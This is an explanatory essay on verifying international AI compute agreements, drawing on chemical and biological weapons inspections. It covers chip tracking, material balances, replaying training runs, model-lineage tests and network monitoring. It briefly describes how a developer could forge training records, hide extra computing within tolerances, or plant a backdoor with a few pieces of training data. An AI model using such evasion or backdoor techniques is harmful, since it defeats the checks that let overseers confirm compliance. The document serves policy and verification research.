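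A large hidden site would need a maintenance crew and engineers who know how to keep thousands of chips working together. Any of them could reveal the site, as a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat. Some proposals for AI agreements would therefore protect whistleblowers or monitor where AI researchers work. A small site needs fewer people and repairs, so leaks are less likely and the physical signs are fainter. Project Bacchus gives a minimum room size for a biological weapons facility, but no official history gives a minimum staff for a secret AI project.

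Because searching for secret data centers is so uncertain, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead. Inspectors who knew where every chip had gone would not need to recognize the building around it as a data center.

### How the limit sets the size

The smallest AI site that matters depends on how much training compute an agreement allows. The time a violator needs to pass the limit is

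training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip).

As in the earlier example, suppose that an H100 achieves 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second. With 100,000 of them, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take

10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (10<sup>5</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or about 290 days. With 10,000 chips it would take eight years, by which time the result would probably be obsolete. But a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a thousand times smaller, and 1,000 chips would finish it in 29 days.

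| Training compute | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

These times are approximate because real runs stop for repairs and chips vary in how efficiently they work together. The calculation also assumes that each run takes place at one site rather than being split among several.

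Actual proposals cover the whole range. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four that give numbers. Two, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would prohibit training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10<sup>25</sup>. A 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would set it at 10<sup>24</sup>, and at 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training. It would also require monitoring of computing clusters with 16 or more H100s, and 16 of these chips fit in a single server rack.

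A violator willing to wait a year gets about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP out of each chip. It would need about 80,000 chips to exceed a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 8,000 for 10<sup>26</sup>, 800 for 10<sup>25</sup> and 80 for 10<sup>24</sup>. If satellites can find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, they could help enforce the highest of these limits, at least against a careless violator. They would be barely useful at 10<sup>26</sup> and almost useless at 10<sup>24</sup>.

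Governments could make verification easier by choosing a high limit, but this would not make the models below it safer. The limit has to reflect how much compute a dangerous model needs. Nobody knows that amount exactly, and it tends to fall as training methods improve. The drafters of the biological protocol faced a similar choice over Russia's proposed thresholds for dangerous organisms.

### The three fields side by side

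The last two columns of the table below show the smallest sites that could exceed the highest and lowest proposed limits in about 290 days, using 100,000 and 100 chips respectively. The AI costs are scaled from the Omaha site, and the floor area for 100,000 chips is scaled from Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for 10,000. The staff entries for all three fields are rough judgments, as are the power entries for biology and chemistry.

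Under the high limit, an AI violator would need a site that costs far more than a nerve agent plant and is harder to disguise. Under the low limit, the site would cost only a few times as much as Project Bacchus and look just as ordinary. Chemical weapons plants fall between these two sites, because they are too large to fit in a room but can pass for civilian factories.

| | Biology | Chemistry, in military quantities | AI, limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | AI, limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
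|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | One room of about 19 square meters | A factory | About 20,000 square meters | A 12-meter container |
| Staff | A few people with practical experience of growing bacteria | Chemists, engineers and plant workers | Specialist engineers and a maintenance crew | A few engineers |
| Cost | $1–1.6 million around 2000 | $30–50 million in 1993, or half that with crude waste handling | About $4.5 billion | About $4.5 million |
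| Power | Ordinary building supply | Ordinary industrial supply | 100–150 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Outward signs | Few, and none that clearly indicate weapons | Exhaust, waste and residue, much of it shared with civilian plants | Construction, substations and large cooling equipment | An ordinary air conditioner |

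## What must a violator store, and what must it keep buying?

A violator who disguises a building still needs supplies for the work inside it. Anyone making tons of nerve agent has to buy tons of ingredients, and inspectors can compare the purchases with what is left. By contrast, a microbiologist can regrow an organism from one vial, and a developer can copy a file of model weights without using anything up, so destroying the known copies does little to show that none remain. AI also depends on chips, which can't be copied this way, and most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on tracking them.

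### The material balance

Inspectors call the comparison of purchases and stocks a material balance. They add up everything a party has acquired and subtract whatever it can account for:

missing quantity = acquired − (used + destroyed + still held)

An honest party with good records should end up close to zero.

Tracking purchases suits chemical weapons because production uses up precursors in proportion to output. According to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, Iraq had declared 17,657 tons of imported precursors and 4,340.5 tons of finished agent by April 1994. Iraq therefore declared about four tons of imports for every ton of agent, and orders of that size leave invoices and shipping papers in several countries.

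Iraq made these declarations to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had set up after the 1991 Gulf War to rid the country of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. On paper, UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq at once and without conditions, which is more than the CWC allows the OPCW.

The nerve agent VX is a good test of what a material balance can establish. By the spring of 1995, Iraq had admitted making 260 kilograms of it. The inspectors knew that Iraq had imported hundreds of tons of two main ingredients. Iraq claimed to have dumped nearly all of one on open ground and in pits, and to have lost the other to bombing. The inspectors found traces at the sites but could not measure quantities. That April, the United Nations (1995) reported that Iraq could not definitively account for ingredients that could have made at least 200 to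 250 tons of VX. In 1996, Iraq admitted making 3.9 tons.

The gap justified suspicion, but it was more than 50 times the amount Iraq eventually admitted. A missing quantity only sets an upper limit on what a party may have made from it, and much of it may be waste or bad accounting. Iraq's accounting was very bad, since it had secretly destroyed weapons, materials and records in 1991 and later gave many figures from memory. It had also used about 101,000 of its 130,000 chemical munitions in combat, so nobody could count them afterward.

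In its summary of the inspections, the United Nations (2006) calls the result a "residue of uncertainty". A government that destroys its weapons in secret may be unable to prove later that it did. American-led forces invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no chemical stockpiles, so inspectors had probably overseen the destruction of the vast majority of what remained in 1991.

### What regrows from one vial

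Bacteria multiply by doubling, and 40 doublings turn one cell into about a trillion. Knowing the size of a stock therefore barely helps inspectors estimate how much its owner could have a month later. Destroying 99 percent of a chemical arsenal removes most of the threat, but a violator left with one of 100 identical vials of bacteria can regrow the rest.

UNSCOM ran into this problem in August 1991, when Iraq reported that it had bought 103 vials of bacteria from foreign suppliers. Iraq handed over 90 unopened and said it had used the other 13. But its scientists could have grown new seed stocks from any opened vial and sent them all over the country. The inspectors considered it virtually impossible to account for those stocks.

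Even an honest government can lose track of seed stock. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and recommended that only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, keep the virus. On July 1, 2014, a scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration was clearing out a shared cold storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, and opened 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him. They held 327 old vials, six of them labeled as smallpox.

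The FDA (2016) never established who had made the smallpox vials or how they got there. It found that it had not completely inventoried its laboratories in 1980, or in 2003, when a federal program to control dangerous organisms took effect. CIDRAP News' *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* dates the vials to February 10, 1954, and reports that virus from at least two grew in laboratory tests. Officials destroyed all six in February 2015 while WHO representatives watched.

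For 34 years, the US government could have sincerely but wrongly declared that it held smallpox at only one laboratory. Nobody had tried to hide the boxes of it stored elsewhere, and an inspector would have even less chance of finding a vial that someone had hidden.

### How missing growth medium exposed Iraq

A biological weapons program can regrow its organisms, but it must keep replacing what they feed on. Bacteria grow in a nutrient mixture called growth medium, and a program that makes thousands of liters of bacteria uses tons of it. Inspectors built much of their case against Iraq's biological weapons program on evidence about growth medium.

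Iraq built its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad between March and December 1988. Iraq used no foreign contractors and bought equipment in the names of other organizations. Foreign governments had not identified the plant by 1991, so their aircraft did not bomb it during the Gulf War. They also did not include it among the suspicious sites they later reported to the inspectors.

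Iraq told UNSCOM that Al Hakam was a civilian plant for making animal feed from microorganisms. The inspectors who first visited in September 1991 doubted this because air defense units surrounded the site, some buildings resembled bunkers, and producing feed there made little economic sense. But samples from the equipment tested negative for weapons agents, and for three years the inspectors had little more than suspicion.

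In autumn 1994, UNSCOM reviewed all its evidence and tried to draw up a material balance of Iraq's growth medium and equipment, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. The United Nations (2003) later reported that former suppliers had provided information about large sales of medium. In 1988 alone, Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons.

Iraq said that the medium was for hospital laboratories and that it had ordered so much by mistake. But its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted almost two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. The medium also arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening.

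Inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage. Iraq claimed it had sent the other 17 tons to hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the Gulf War. It produced some delivery documents but later admitted it had "recreated" them. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former inspector, gives slightly higher figures of 42 tons imported and 20 missing, but her figures cover all imports before 1991 (summarized in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*).

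UNSCOM confronted Iraq in February 1995. Iraq denied everything until July 1, when it admitted producing biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam but still denied putting them into weapons. On August 7 General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programs, defected. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). It later lowered its count of bombs to 157. Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision in 1996.

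The accounting helped produce Iraq's first admission, which came before the defector provided any help. Inspectors had also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, and Iraq needed a favorable report from UNSCOM before the Security Council would lift sanctions. A government under less pressure could have kept denying. The accounting also did not show where Iraq had used the missing tons. Inspectors visited a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah several times between 1991 and 1995 and judged it legitimate, until Iraq revealed that it had made botulinum toxin there.

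The case weakens the usual contrast between chemistry and biology, because a large biological program also needs a bulk input that inspectors can count. The contrast still holds for a small program, because inspectors could not pick out a few kilograms of growth medium among the purchases of hospitals and universities. A determined government can also stop importing medium. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, found that the country had researched making its own in the 1990s to get around sanctions.

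Small errors in the accounts can matter too. Iraq declared that it had lost about 550 kilograms of growth medium, less than 2 percent of its 1988 imports. A former member of the program told the Iraq Survey Group that this medium had been used to make undeclared anthrax.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Model weights resemble seed stock. They can be copied exactly, and the original stays in place. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example, which has a trillion weights (also called parameters), would take a little over two hours to send over a connection that carries a billion bits a second.

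A material balance does not work for something that people can copy easily. An inspector can watch a technician erase a drive and confirm that it is blank, but learns nothing about a second drive in another building. Even an inspector who found that drive might not recognize its contents, because the owner could have encrypted them to look like random data. To prove deletion, the owner would have to show that no copy exists anywhere.

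The owner of an AI model may not know that someone has copied its weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls copying them trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. It describes five security levels for AI developers, set out in a report by RAND, an American research institute. The top level is meant to withstand the most capable state espionage organizations, which may have more than 1,000 staff. The report's lead author, Sella Nevo, said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that nobody could extract its weights.

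A developer could therefore declare every copy of its model that it knew of while a foreign intelligence agency held a stolen one. The FDA similarly did not know about the smallpox it was storing. Theft also lets a violator get a model without doing the large training run that a compute cap is supposed to prevent.

Developers can slow thieves down by limiting how fast data leaves the building. At 100 kilobytes a second, a terabyte would take 116 days to leave. This helps an honest owner protect its model, but it would not stop a dishonest one from carrying a drive out.

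### Following chips from the factory to the data center

Chips are much easier to account for than weights. They last for years, developers need them to train and run models, and making advanced ones requires an extremely complex factory.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

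Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of production. Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. In practice, this could work as follows:

1. At the factory, inspectors record the serial number of every working chip and watch the staff destroy the defective ones.
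2. At the packaging plant, they compare the number of finished chips with the memory makers' deliveries. Each model of chip contains a fixed amount of memory, so the two figures should match.
3. Sellers and buyers report every transfer, and the agreement forbids transfers to anyone outside the monitored system.
4. At the data center, inspectors check the installed chips against the registry and return later to confirm that they are still there.

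UNSCOM used a similar method to account for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991. Inspectors dug up the wreckage and compared serial numbers with the supplier's records.

Iraq had also tried to manipulate this count by claiming to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed only 83. It wanted to hide that it was making its own engines. The owner of a data center could similarly report working chips as broken, so inspectors would have to see the broken chips and check their serial numbers.

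Tracking new chips would not locate those that companies had already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2025 data from Epoch AI that put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a number that has grown since. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even for chips with known owners, the location is often unknown.

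Smuggling makes the records less reliable. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and American prosecutors have charged several groups with evading the rules through intermediaries and false paperwork. These cases show that smugglers divert chips after apparently legal sales, but prosecutors see only the smugglers who get caught. Koopmanschap and Barten add that stealing chips in transit becomes more practical the fewer chips a violator needs.

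### How accurate the count has to be

One percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000. If each did as much useful work as the H100 in the earlier examples, together they could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in under five months. The table shows what share of the world's chips would be enough to exceed each proposed limit within a year, based on the earlier H100 figures and treating every chip as an H100.

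| Limit on training compute | Chips needed | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 80,000 | 0.4 percent |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 8,000 | 0.04 percent |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 800 | 0.004 percent |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 80 | 0.0004 percent |

UNSCOM failed to account for 0.24 percent of Iraq's Scuds, which was an excellent result. The same failure rate for chips would leave about 49,000 unaccounted for. That is too few to break the highest limit within a year, but six times as many as a violator would need to break a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

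These comparisons assume the worst case, in which one violator holds all the missing chips. Most would probably be missing because many different owners had lost paperwork, forgotten spares or scrapped chips without reporting it, just as most of Iraq's missing VX ingredients apparently never became weapons. But inspectors would have to investigate a great many gaps in the records to learn which had innocent explanations.

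Time would help inspectors because chips break and newer ones outperform them, so a hidden stock loses value if its owner cannot replace it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, with reliable tracking of new chips, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement begins. Smallpox virus, by contrast, survived 60 years in a cardboard box. The inspectors' advantage shrinks if better training methods let the violator do more with the same chips.

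### Weights as seed stock, chips as fermenters

Weights are like seed stock, because one hidden copy is enough to restore the whole supply. Chips are like fermenters and other production equipment, because they last for years and limit how much their owner can produce. Electricity is the nearest equivalent of growth medium, since training uses it up roughly in proportion to the computation.

| | Biology | AI | How well inspectors can account for it |
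|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself or is easy to copy | Seed stock | Model weights | Badly in both fields |
| Lasts for years | Fermenters | Chips | Badly for fermenters, fairly well for large numbers of chips |
| Is used up | Growth medium | Electricity | Only when the quantities are large |

Electricity is harder to trace than growth medium because almost everyone buys it and buyers don't stockpile it. At 1 kW per chip, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on H100s would use about 700 million kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as 65,000 American homes use in a year. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would use roughly as much as 65 homes do in a year.

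Chips are also harder to replace than fermenters. When foreign governments refused export licenses for large fermenters, Iraq took smaller ones from a veterinary laboratory and a protein plant and moved them to Al Hakam. A developer that cannot get frontier AI chips has no comparable local substitute. It could collect many gaming chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis, but these are less suitable for large training runs.

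Seed stock and weights differ in where the first copy comes from. Many dangerous bacteria live in soil or sick animals, so a violator that loses its stock may be able to find more. Frontier weights exist only because someone paid for a very large training run. In this respect they are more like smallpox, which no longer occurs in nature, than anthrax, so preventing the first copy is more valuable than it is for most organisms.

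AI differs most clearly from biological weapons once the product exists. An army can use its biological weapons even after inspectors have destroyed every fermenter, but a model cannot run without chips. Controlling chips therefore limits how widely a violator can use a model it has already trained or stolen, though it cannot prevent all use. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model, and inspectors tracking 20 million chips would be unlikely to notice that 13 were missing.

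## What can inspectors learn from samples and records?

Purchase records can show that something is missing, but inspectors need evidence from the site to learn what anyone did with it. A soil sample can prove that someone used a nerve agent years earlier. A swab from a fermenter can identify a bacterium exactly without showing why it was grown. The evidence in a data center consists of files and logs, which can let inspectors check a declared training run more precisely than they could check any batch of chemicals. But if a violator has erased the records of a secret run, inspectors may have nothing left to sample.

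### From the soil to the laboratory

At a chemical plant, the host's staff normally take the samples at points the inspectors choose, while the inspectors watch. The host may keep a portion of each sample. The CWC favors analysis on the spot, so inspectors bring a portable instrument that combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph vaporizes the sample and sends it through a long, thin tube, from which different compounds emerge at different times. The spectrometer breaks each compound into charged fragments and measures their masses. Software compares the timing and fragment pattern with an OPCW database of warfare agents, precursors and breakdown products.

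The software has a "blinded" mode that shows only matches with the database. If a factory is making a secret new drug, the instrument detects its ingredients, but the inspectors see only that the sample contains nothing relevant to the treaty. But the software cannot flag an agent that is missing from the database.

If a result needs confirmation, the OPCW divides the sample and sends portions to at least two designated laboratories, which must keep passing its proficiency tests. Each laboratory also receives clean samples and samples spiked with known chemicals, without being told which is which. The host keeps a portion of the original sample and can analyze it if it disputes the findings.

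Even good laboratories can reach different results. In 1998 an American army laboratory reported breakdown products of VX on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads, although Iraq denied ever filling warheads with VX. A Swiss laboratory found none on other fragments, and a French laboratory's result was ambiguous.

Inspectors look for breakdown products because the agents disappear. Sarin reacts with water, usually within days, to form isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which slowly turns into methylphosphonic acid. Both acids can stay in soil for years because their carbon-phosphorus bond is very stable. Hosing down a reactor therefore turns leftover sarin into the compounds inspectors look for.

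In August 1988 Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish village of Birjinni. Almost four years later, investigators from Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch collected soil and metal fragments from the bomb craters and sent them to Porton Down, Britain's chemical defense laboratory. Chemists there found both of sarin's breakdown acids in six soil samples, and mustard gas or its breakdown product in six others. A painted metal fragment had a trace of sarin itself on it.

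Survivors had told the investigators where to dig, and a bombed village has no innocent source of sarin. Samples from a factory can be harder to interpret. Methylphosphonic acid forms from a common flame retardant as well as from sarin, so finding it alone at a plant that makes flame retardants would prove little, though finding isopropyl methylphosphonic acid there would be much harder to explain.

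### What DNA can identify

Biologists can identify organisms at least as precisely as chemists can identify compounds. PCR makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA if the sample contains it, so even a few cells can be enough to detect an organism. Sequencing reads the whole genome and can distinguish two strains of anthrax bacteria that differ in only a few of their roughly five million DNA letters. PCR could also protect business secrets much as blinded software does, because it detects only the stretches that inspectors choose to test for.

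A match is hard to interpret because anthrax bacteria live in soil in many countries, and vaccine makers and veterinary laboratories keep them lawfully. A positive result is damaging mainly if the host has denied having the organism. A negative result may mean only that the staff cleaned the equipment, since steam and bleach can destroy bacteria and much of their DNA. Honest manufacturers also sterilize fermenters between batches. UNSCOM's samples from Al Hakam tested negative even though the plant had made anthrax in bulk.

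The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue and notes from 42 autopsies. In 1993, they and American colleagues published their findings, which included damage around the lungs showing that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. A year later, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on one particular day.

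The autopsies and the map had established what happened, and they depended on two doctors who disobeyed the authorities. DNA evidence added less. Tests published in 1998 found several varieties of anthrax in the tissue, which would be odd in a natural outbreak. But when scientists sequenced the bacteria's genome in 2016, they found an ordinary strain with no sign of genetic engineering.

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, shows how much investigators can learn from biological evidence when they have almost unlimited resources. The bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which many laboratories used. Scientists noticed a few unusual-looking colonies among those grown from the letters and found the mutations responsible. The FBI then collected more than 1,000 Ames samples from laboratories in the United States and abroad and tested them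 for four of these mutations. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to one flask at an army laboratory in Maryland.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere. More than 100 people had access to the bacteria. Genetic evidence helped investigators narrow the search to a laboratory, but the case against Ivins rested on other evidence, such as his working hours.

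### Re-running part of a training run

AI developers save the state of a model at intervals during training so that they can resume after a breakdown. Each saved state, called a checkpoint, contains the weights at that moment. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using such records for verification. (Chinchilla was a language model.) His design has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip records a hash of the part of the model in its memory. A hash is a short number computed from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but any change to the file produces a different hash.
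2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and the checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the recorded weights, and parts of it are open to re-running.

A developer that had secretly trained a model would own chips with hashes it could not explain. Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumes 10 million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100. This work would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Detecting a run one-thirtieth that size would require about 30 times as many checks.

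The design fails if a developer can forge a transcript. The developer might choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or arrange the data so that each step moves the weights in the direction it wants. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes blocking both by requiring the developer to commit in advance to a random procedure for setting the starting weights and data order.

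Choi and colleagues also found a test for invented checkpoints that takes little computation. A model performs unusually well on text it has just trained on, and this advantage then fades. Each genuine checkpoint should therefore do best on the data that came immediately before it. The checks added as little as 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run. But Choi and colleagues tested them only on small models, and acknowledged that the checks are not provably robust and would almost certainly miss a change to a few pieces of data.

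For stronger evidence, inspectors can re-run a segment from one checkpoint and see whether they arrive at the next. They can't re-run everything, so the developer must not know in advance which segments they will choose. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first files hashes of all its checkpoints, and then a random number that nobody could have predicted determines which segments inspectors re-run. The developer can delete the other checkpoints, which would otherwise take up a lot of storage. Saving the one-terabyte model from the earlier example every hour for 100 days would fill 2,400 terabytes.

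The number of random checks inspectors need depends on the fraction of the run's segments that are false, not on the run's length. If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The same 300 checks would almost certainly miss a single false segment among a million.

That weakness matters more for some rules than others. A developer can't hide a tenfold breach of a compute cap in one segment. But Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few pieces of data can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

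### Matching every bit

Until recently, an honest developer and an honest inspector could re-run the same segment and get slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds down both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. AI chips split each sum into many parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) concludes that comparing the two outputs is not enough, since even a correct computation may fail to match.

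Inspectors can allow for this by accepting small differences, as *SciCheck* does, but a cheat can try to hide changes within the tolerance. The alternative is to fix the order of every sum, as Donaghy and his colleagues at the company Gensyn did for Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can replay any step of its main training run on an ordinary processor or graphics chip and get exactly the published result. The team released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and wants many volunteers to share the work of checking the whole run.

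*ReplayAudit* (2026) extends exact matching to the fine-tuning of models with 7 to 14 billion weights. All 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit, and the method slowed each training step by about 9 to 11 percent.

Replaying a step is a more exact check than any chemical inspection, because the result either matches in every digit or does not. If a chemical plant measures its 40 tons of precursor to within 1 percent, 400 kilograms could go missing without showing up in the accounts.

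However, a match proves only that the declared program turns the declared data into the recorded weights. Baker and colleagues warn that the program might look like training code but copy in finished weights hidden in the data. A re-run would copy the same weights again, so inspectors would also have to examine the code. Reinforcement learning creates another gap. The model generates much of its own data as it learns, so nobody can fix a random order for the data in advance.

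Re-running also requires the inspected party to provide its data, code and checkpoints. Gensyn published these voluntarily, but a frontier developer would regard them as some of its most valuable secrets. The re-run would have to take place in a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The data center would also have to be fairly large, since replaying 1 percent of a 100-day run on 10,000 H100s would take 1,000 H100s ten days.

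In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classed proof of training as plausible but said it had no working prototype. Open-1B, released that September, is a working prototype for small models. Developers still have to show that exact replay works for models perhaps a hundred times larger than those in *ReplayAudit*, trained across tens of thousands of chips.

### Which model is it?

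If a model must be tested before release, inspectors need to know that the developer is running the model it submitted. They can check by recomputing some of the developer's recorded answers. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that unmodified software usually gives identical results when the chip type, software versions and certain settings are the same. Of these, only the number of requests a chip handles at once changes constantly, and the developer would have to log it.

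Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. For a small model, it reproduced the calculations of four chip types exactly, down to the last bit. The rounding errors can thus identify the equipment, much as a pattern of fragments identifies a chemical compound. Undeclared software changes, or undeclared requests processed alongside declared ones, would usually alter these errors. The method fails for some compressed models because the order in which they add numbers varies unpredictably. Imitating chips is also slow. One expert told Baker and colleagues that it costs around 10,000 times as much as using real chips, so inspectors would mostly need the same types of chip as the developer.

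Inspectors may also want to know where a model came from. A developer could claim to have trained a model from scratch when it had modified a stolen or forbidden one. Training starts from random weights, so two independently trained models shouldn't match weight by weight, whereas fine-tuning an existing model usually leaves most of its original pattern in place. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University compared all 210 pairs among 21 openly available models and correctly identified every related pair. Their tests worked even when someone had fine-tuned a model or removed parts of it. They designed another test to work on models that someone has deliberately disguised, but its error rate is less certain.

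Lineage tests, which check whether two models share an ancestor, work today but need the weights of both models. Inspectors would have to build a reference collection, as the FBI did with samples of Ames anthrax, and the collection would lack any model a developer had kept secret. A match also doesn't reveal who made the copy or when. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model may gain many of the old one's abilities, but its training starts from new random weights, so comparing weights would not reveal the connection.

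### Undeclared work in a known data center

A successful re-run shows that a declared job was genuine, but the same chips could have trained a secret model before or after it. Baker and colleagues propose checking this with a material balance for computing time:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours in operation − chip-hours needed for the declared jobs

Electricity meters on the servers can measure how long the chips were running. It is harder to estimate how long the declared jobs should have taken, because a chip may achieve anywhere from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of its maximum speed. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s worked at 40 percent of their maximum for 100 days. If the owner secretly reached 50 percent, the declared job would take only 80 days, leaving 20 days for a hidden run of about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than eight times the lowest proposed limit. If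 inspectors assumed 50 percent for everyone, they would wrongly accuse an honest owner that managed only 40. Baker and colleagues think the method best suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

The pattern of power use might give further clues, since large training runs draw high power steadily for weeks. Ansari reports that programs using power, network and chip measurements have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But the owners in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against owners who disguise their workloads, or published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Inspectors can therefore use power meters for rough monitoring, but not yet to support an accusation.

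Network monitoring would record what data the chips exchange. Devices between individual chips would capture the most data, but they would have to fit into proprietary connections that carry around a terabyte a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes monitoring only the cables that connect the data center to the outside world. A device would compute hashes of everything that passes through. The inspectors would receive the hashes, and the owner would store the data. Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility for analysis. The paper calculates that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an owner that misreported one record in 1,000.

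The arrangement resembles a split sample. The owner keeps the only readable portion, and the hash shows whether the owner has altered it. The device also changes the timing of messages and rewrites spare fields in them, because an owner could use either to smuggle out information. It would make it hard to send the result of a secret training run out by cable, but it would not prevent the run itself, and guards or cameras would still have to stop people from carrying drives out. The owner might have to store its traffic for years. The device is still a design, but its inventors estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

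Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler approach of limiting how much data the cables can carry. For example, chips could be placed in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but would be very inefficient as part of a large training run. Inspectors would then mostly check wiring instead of interpreting records.

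The most complete information is inside the chips. An H100 already counts its operations and data transfers, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to stop owners from falsifying them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, which would take another four years to become widespread. Shavit's random hashes would need similar protection. Millions of existing chips may never be secure enough, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

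### Six layers of verification

Because each method can fail, Baker and colleagues recommended in July 2025 that states combine six largely independent layers of verification. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, and that a violator would have trouble defeating all six. The table lists what they said was missing.

| Layer | Evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
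| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Well-tested security designs in leading chips; ways to check a finished chip against its design and to recognize disguised workloads |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Suitable taps; a method for proving from the data that the chips ran only the declared workload; small computing clusters that both sides can guard |
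| Sensors outside the chips, combined with re-running | Power use and other physical measurements | Suitable sensors; tests for code and data built to fool a re-run; accurate predictions of a job's speed and power use; tamper-proof server cases |
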